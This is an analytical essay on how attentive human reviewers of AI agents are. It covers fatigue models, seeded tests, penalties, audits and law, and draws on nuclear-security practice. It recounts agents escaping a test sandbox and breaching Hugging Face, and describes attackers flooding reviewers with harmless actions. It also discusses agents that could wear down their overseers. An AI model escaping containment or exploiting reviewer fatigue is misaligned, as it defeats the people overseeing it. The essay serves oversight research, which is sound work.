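C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 reviews, is right 60% of the time by the 45th, and is right 20% of the time from the 65th onward, with no recovery. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
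|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse in each case because reviewing harmless actions makes the reviewer less reliable on dangerous ones. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way.

How much the result matters depends on how steep the curve is. While reliability is falling, each additional review lowers the reliability of every later one by two percentage points. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, one more review causes about 0.2 extra misses. It prevents p × r misses, where p is the chance that the action under review is dangerous and r is the reviewer's reliability. With r at 60%, the review prevents more misses than it causes only if p is above one-third.

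Airport screeners tire much more slowly than Turan's simulated reviewer. In the study by Meuter and Lacherez, busy screeners' hit rate fell from 94% to 87% over 30 minutes and at least 160 images, or about 0.04 percentage points an image. At that rate, with ten dangerous actions to come, a review would be worthwhile whenever p was above about 0.5%. Agent records take longer to read than X-ray images and may tire people faster, but nobody has measured by how much. Without that measurement, the model supports limiting harmless alerts but can't be used to decide how many to allow.

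Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, much like the "alarm stacking" that the NRC warns about at nuclear sites. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a system that sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the system sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack began to work. With enough harmless actions, however, the attack succeeded just as often as it did at the 88% rate.

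Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less. But an employer who wants to measure hit rates first needs a written standard for what counts as a problem, or it will partly be measuring how cautious each reviewer is.

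### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues attribute fatigue partly to how companies design agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent asks for approval at moments that suit its own process. They argue that this adds to the volume of records, the shortcuts and the loss of skill described earlier.

Developers often use people's approval to evaluate or train AI systems, and a careless approval looks the same in the data as a careful one. According to this argument, training on such approvals could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intended it. Such agents would make careless approval even more likely.

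The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The volume of agents' output is easy to observe, and interviews and experiments show people relying on shortcuts. The evidence that skills decline comes mostly from other uses of automation and AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study did not test whether participants became worse at catching an AI's mistakes. The training loop is a plausible prediction that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

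The opposing view is that attention is limited and people are right to use it selectively. Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly when they checked important work more closely than trivial work. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in less friction, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

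Both sides want to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work so that a person can review it as a whole. The two sides disagree more about whether current tools let people notice when they need to look. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). These figures cover only the problems that users noticed.

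Selective review therefore works best when mistakes are visible. The silent defects in the programming experiment were not visible, and people were confident about most of the ones they missed. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, chooses what to review, and it brings in the user only after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. The user could have corrected that mistake best but was not asked to review the action.

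Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The improvement between the two halves of the programming experiment suggests that they may, at least when they find out what they missed.

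### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely cause until 20 July. A delay like this can arise because there was no alert, nobody saw the alert, or the people who saw it didn't act effectively. For several dates, OpenAI's technical report has enough detail to tell which of these happened.

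| Date | Sign of a problem | Did anyone see it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent's disallowed internet access | Yes, an internal team | No response that prevented the later events |
| 27 June | An alert from a security monitoring tool | Yes, responders investigated | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed | Yes, responders investigated | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and restricted access; tests resumed on 7 July |
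| 19 July | An alert about suspicious internal activity | Yes | By the next day, staff had identified the likely cause and begun containment |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Missed" is misleading for the alerts in June and early July, because staff investigated both. They correctly traced the June alert to the hacking test but let the test continue, which in hindsight was an error.

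That decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. People running a test of hacking ability expect to see signs of hacking, so an alert during one is weaker evidence of trouble than the same alert elsewhere. The officers at Y-12 made a similar judgement when they took the hammering for maintenance work. In both cases, the harmless explanation was likely, but the consequences of being wrong were serious enough to justify a closer look or a pause.

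Some of the information also did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another, although an internal team had seen some of it in May. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. More attentive reviewers would not have solved this without a way to connect one team's observation with another team's alert.

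The days after the breach are harder to interpret. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI dates its own detection to 19 July. If no alert arrived in the six days after the breach peaked, the gap was in the monitoring, because the people overseeing it had no alert to miss. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

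Sometimes a monitor detects something but nobody receives the alert. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's system from blocking harmful biological content and from recording what it flagged, so even an attentive reviewer could not have seen the flags. Anthropic later had a model search the chats, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test chats, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the chats they read, but the model may have missed harmful ones.

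For another set of incidents, it is unclear whether there was even an alert. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the company's test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier version of the question had not addressed it. Without an answer, people outside the company cannot tell whether someone monitoring the environments missed something or nobody was monitoring them.

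CyberScoop reported that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem stays unresolved. The automatic pause would limit the harm if the person watching missed or ignored an alert. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue, so the plan would have helped only if the problem had still counted as unresolved after that advice.

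## Applying the nuclear inspection regime to AI monitoring staff

The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 were awake and had investigated the alert. Radio calls and surprise visits would not have changed their decision, because those checks detect only people who are asleep, distracted or away from their posts. Most of the nuclear regime would be useful at an AI company only if it were changed to also detect people who look busy but don't examine what they approve.

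AI companies have a large advantage over nuclear sites in detecting lapses, because a reviewer's console can record which files the reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer decided, while a guard's nap leaves no trace unless somebody sees it. The table matches each part of the nuclear regime with the lapse it mainly addresses.

| Part of the regime | Lapse it mainly addresses | Main change for AI reviewers |
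|---|---|---|
| Work-hour limits | Sleep | Count all duties, and limit alerts as well as hours |
| Rotation | Sleep and distraction | Use it to maintain skills as well as to rest |
| Attentiveness checks | Absence and sleep | Ask about the alert, not just for a reply |
| Unannounced visits | Sleep and distraction | Replay past decisions |
| Peer reporting | Sleep and distraction | Invite reports about workload and pressure too |
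| Licensee logs | Any lapse that somebody noticed | Record how many checks took place, not only the failures |
| Seeded tests | All three forms | Keep writing new tests, and keep them secret |
| Reactive inspections | Any lapse behind a known event | Begin after missed tests as well as after incidents |
| Penalties | Deliberate neglect | Treat an honest miss differently from a cover-up |

### Hours, rotation and attentiveness checks

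Limits on working hours are well supported by evidence, since even one short night measurably slows people's reactions. The effect is biological, so it should apply to reviewers as much as to guards. But the guards filmed at Peach Bottom had worked within their limits, and a well-rested reviewer can still clear a queue without reading it. AI companies would also have to decide which hours to count. A limit on console time alone would leave out the other work that Anthropic's reviewers, who are researchers, presumably have. It would also leave out the full day that on-call staff may have worked before an alert wakes them at night.

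For a reviewer with a long queue, the number of alerts may matter more than the number of hours worked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. It says that if the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An AI company can reduce its alerts because it controls the agents that cause them, whereas a nuclear plant can't control the animals that set off its fence alarms. The maximum is hard to choose because nobody has measured how quickly reading agent records tires people.

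Rotation has weaker support. Short breaks helped people in laboratory vigilance tasks, but airport screeners who worked at their own pace performed almost as well after an hour, and a reviewer with plenty of time for each alert is more like the screeners. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which also preserves the skills a reviewer needs to disagree with the AI monitor. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. Neither tested the idea on reviewers, although more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects in the programming experiment.

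The simplest equivalent of a radio call would be a button that the reviewer has to press every 15 minutes. This would detect an absent reviewer, but someone who approves everything unread would pass every time. A better check would require reviewers to answer questions about the alert itself. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished task and say where someone could have intervened, then scoring the answers for accuracy and missed steps. Neither proposal comes with trial results, and a reviewer could defeat both by having a language model write the answers.

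### Replaying decisions instead of visiting

At nuclear sites, the main weakness of supervisors' visits was that guards had time to wake up before the supervisor arrived. Checking past decisions avoids this problem, because a reviewer who learns of the check cannot go back and read the alert properly before deciding.

Suppose four reviewers each handle 25 alerts a day, and one real problem arrives every ten days. If one reviewer dismisses 5% of alerts without opening the attached files, a supervisor who checks 59 of that reviewer's decisions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one such dismissal. A reviewer makes enough decisions for this sample in three days, and the supervisor can see immediately from the console record whether the reviewer opened the files.

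However, a reviewer can open a file without reading it. Once reviewers know that supervisors count opened files, some will open them just to have that recorded. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim at it. They suggest checking, among other signs, whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. This is harder to fake out of habit, but a reviewer could still do it.

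Replaying decisions would also find very few missed problems. If the four reviewers miss half of the real problems and a second person re-examines 10% of all dismissals, the sample would include a missed problem only about once every 200 days. Replays can show whether reviewers follow a sensible procedure, but to measure what they miss, the company needs items whose correct answer it already knows.

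### Seeded tests at the example desk

The evidence for seeded tests comes from airports, because the mock attacks at nuclear plants do not test whether an operator notices an intruder. At the example desk, each reviewer sees a real problem about every 40 days, so it would take more than three years to see 29. The company also wouldn't know about the problems everybody missed.

Five seeded tests a day would give the desk 5.1 problems among 105 items, raising prevalence from 0.1% to about 4.9%. The desk would complete 29 tests in six days. If it passed them all, the company could claim an average hit rate of at least 90% on problems like those in the tests. But each reviewer would get only 1.25 tests a day and would need 24 days to complete 29.

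A reviewer who dismisses everything is much easier to detect. They would miss five tests in a row within four days, whereas a reviewer with an 84% hit rate would miss five in a row by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

Higher prevalence should also make reviewers more willing to report problems. The table assumes eight-hour days and reviewers with d' = 2 who try to minimize errors. People follow that strategy only partly, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact percentages.

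| Alerts a day | Seeded tests a day | Prevalence | Expected hit rate | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 5 | 4.9% | 31% | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.6% | 6% | under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.9% | 31% | under 2 minutes |

In the last two rows, alerts and real problems both increase tenfold while the company still has four reviewers. The same five tests then raise the prevalence much less. Fifty tests would restore it, but reviewers would still have less than two minutes for each item, and their sensitivity might well drop below 2. Nuclear sites rarely face this problem because the fences they monitor do not grow tenfold in a year.

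Somebody also has to write the tests, about 1,800 a year at five a day. Most people can recognise a person climbing a fence, but it may take an experienced programmer to see that an agent has quietly weakened a security check. The test writers therefore need at least as much expertise as the reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies also replay real near misses. Experts with enough time would determine the right answer, and the company would then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

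Cases on which the experts disagree would make poor tests, since a "miss" might be a reasonable difference of opinion. The company should also keep the tests from the reviewers' supervisors, because at Y-12 it was supervisors who leaked the written test.

### Colleagues' reports, logs and investigations

Workers at a nuclear plant can see a guard asleep, but AI monitoring staff are unlikely to notice a colleague approving alerts without reading them, especially if the team works remotely. They may know more about why alerts go unread. A reviewer could report that a manager sets speed targets or that the queue has become too long to read.

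A new Illinois law offers one model for handling such reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large AI developers must keep an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. At Peach Bottom, supervisors failed to act on what the guard with the camera told them, so a route to the directors could have helped. But anonymity gives little protection on a four-person desk, where colleagues can often guess who complained.

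A nuclear licensee's log lists only the inattentive guards somebody caught, so an empty log could mean that every guard was attentive or that nobody caught the ones who weren't. An AI company could also record how many decisions it replayed and how many seeded tests it ran, along with the failures. Reid and colleagues would also track how long alerts wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often reviewers escalate alerts or overrule the system. A sudden change in one of these figures could prompt the company to investigate even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

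Investigators at Y-12 had little evidence of how officers treated alarms on ordinary nights. The console's records would provide that evidence for AI monitoring staff. After a missed alert, investigators could compare it with the reviewer's last 100 similar alerts. The miss was probably an error of judgement if the reviewer had examined all of them with the same care, and probably a habit if the reviewer had opened none of the files.

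Finding the cause is of little use unless someone can act on it. The NRC can demand records, impose fines and shut a plant, but a company's internal reviewers have only the authority their managers give them. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the power to stop an agent, cut off its access to tools and reverse its actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from the work they approve. Someone whose own project depends on an agent has a reason to let it continue.

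### Punishment and honest reporting

Attentive people miss some tests, so punishing every miss would punish them too. At the example desk, a reviewer with an 84% hit rate misses about one seeded test every five working days. Most of the programmers who failed to fix a silent defect had examined the code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

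Penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Suppose a reviewer realises that they dismissed a real problem too quickly. Admitting it brings a penalty A. Hiding it brings a larger penalty H, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. A purely self-interested reviewer will admit the mistake only if:

A < q × H

If a second person re-examines 10% of dismissals and recognises 80% of the mistakes among them, q is 8%. The penalty for hiding a mistake would then have to be more than 12.5 times the penalty for admitting it. A company can hardly impose a penalty 12.5 times as severe as firing someone, so if it fires people who admit mistakes, it should expect very few admissions.

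The simplest solution is not to punish an honest mistake that the reviewer reports promptly, and to save punishment for repeated neglect or a cover-up. Some reviewers would report their mistakes even if they faced punishment, out of conscience or worry about their colleagues. But the filmed Peach Bottom guards whom the NRC interviewed admitted nothing, and the guard who filmed them lost his access to the site. These cases come from one plant, and no experiment has tested how different penalties affect honesty among staff who monitor AI.

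The same reasoning applies to companies. Fining a company for each lapse it finds would give it a reason to stop looking. A regulator could instead penalise the company for failing to run tests or for hiding the results. The size of the penalty matters too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties under the Illinois law as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, roughly the smallest to face the law's main duties.

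### The privacy cost of tracking reviewers

Employers could watch reviewers much more closely than nuclear sites watch guards. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) examine AI tools for monitoring staff at nuclear facilities, including systems that infer fatigue from facial expressions, eye movements, breathing and heart rate. They warn that such a system may mistake a medical condition or disability for impairment, and that someone could falsely accuse a colleague.

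Tests for fatigue also produce many false alarms when fatigue is rare. If 1% of reviewers are tired and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both tired and alert reviewers, half of its warnings will be false. Baweja and colleagues recommend confirming each warning with a different method, letting medical staff consider other explanations, and keeping health data strictly separate from personnel records.

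These tools are also poorly suited to detecting careless approval, since eye movements and heart measurements were little help in the programming experiment. The most intrusive data would therefore add little to what seeded tests and console records already provide. A camera makes more sense for a guard in a tower, because closed eyes directly show the lapse the employer is looking for.

Console records also intrude on reviewers' privacy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring oversight this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge people's performance. A company could limit this by routinely reporting results only for the whole desk and looking at individuals only after a warning sign. The desk's result would also be available in six days instead of 24. But a desk-wide result could hide one weak reviewer among three good ones, so the company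 would have to accept either some individual tracking or a delay in finding that reviewer.

### Who could inspect from outside

Several laws and proposals could give outsiders access to an AI company's monitoring desk, but none specifically requires those outsiders to measure whether the company's reviewers pay attention.

The EU AI Act comes closest, since its *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must enable its overseers to monitor it properly and to remain aware of automation bias. An AI company's monitoring desk would be covered only if the system it oversees counts as high-risk.

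Awareness is also a weak standard. In a flight experiment, training people about automation bias did not help them notice what the computer had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as a system's design and the setting where people use it. The paper also examines how hard a duty about awareness would be to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appears on the screen much more easily than whether anyone heeds it.

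An Illinois law, passed as Senate Bill 315, places its main duties on developers that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From 1 January 2028, these developers must each hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance and internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

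An auditor could probably ask to see reviewers' test results, because the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. It also requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. But the sections on the framework and the audit do not mention reviewers' attentiveness. If a company committed in its framework to five seeded tests a day, the auditor could check that it ran them, but without a commitment to testing the auditor would have no such standard to apply.

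The bill's reporting deadline also depends on attentive staff. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If a reviewer carelessly dismisses the decisive alert, the developer could argue that the 72 hours have not begun.

California has focused on auditors, in two bills that became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029, with rules on independence and a way to report misconduct. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes steps the state must take by 1 January 2028 towards designating expert organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. These laws may make outside assessments more trustworthy, but neither summary mentions testing a company's own reviewers.

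Voluntary pledges might get outside observers into AI companies sooner. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could observe ordinary shifts, much as the NRC's resident inspectors do. However, a pledge does not give them the NRC's power to demand records or order changes, and their ability to run seeded tests on reviewers will depend on the access each company allows.

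A legal regime for incidents would give the government more power. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a system, AI companies write a structured argument that it is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and require changes.

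If a company claimed in its argument that its reviewers catch 90% of dangerous actions, a run of missed seeded tests would count as an incident under this definition, even if no agent had done harm. But a company could avoid this by making no claim about its reviewers. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, although Ortega notes that the approach could in principle extend to systems used inside a company.

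Some policy writers favour continuous supervision for AI, which would not depend on an incident. Bank regulators already work this way. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A supervisor with similar access to an AI company could request a random sample of the previous day's dismissed alerts without warning the reviewers. The main risk is that supervisors who spend years with one company, or hope to work there later, become too lenient. Continuous supervision is also expensive, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

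### The case for fewer human checks

This effort may seem misplaced if people are bad at monitoring. Programmers in the experiment failed to fix most of the silent defects, while an AI monitor can read every record and doesn't get tired. Mitchell and colleagues consider a stronger version of this argument, in which developers eventually make AI systems so reliable that vigilant human oversight becomes unnecessary.

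They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approval could work against it. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging, in which case adding a second AI monitor would help little.

Automatically pausing agents until a reviewer releases them would help with some lapses. A sleeping reviewer would then delay the work but let nothing dangerous through. A careless reviewer would still release the agent, so the company would need seeded tests to measure how often that happens.

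Automation can also make the remaining human checks more effective. Suppose an automatic filter at the example desk closes 80% of harmless alerts and wrongly closes 5% of real problems. With five seeded tests a day, about 25 items remain, and a fifth of them are problems. By the same formula as before, reviewers would catch 59% of all real problems, up from 31%. One person could handle all 25 items and would complete 29 tests in six days.

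The filter would probably remove the easiest harmless alerts and leave the reviewer with harder decisions. But even if d' fell from 2 to 1.5, the desk would still catch 41% of real problems. These results support having fewer people review alerts, if the filter works as well as the company believes.

The filter would wrongly close one real problem every 200 days, among about 16,000 harmless alerts, so checking it by hand would be almost hopeless. Seeded tests are a better option, because a program can process thousands of them overnight and, unlike a person, doesn't become less accurate through fatigue or because problems are rare. The tests would cover only the kinds of problem somebody thought to include, so the company would still need people to look for new kinds. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, partly so that they keep the skills this search requires.
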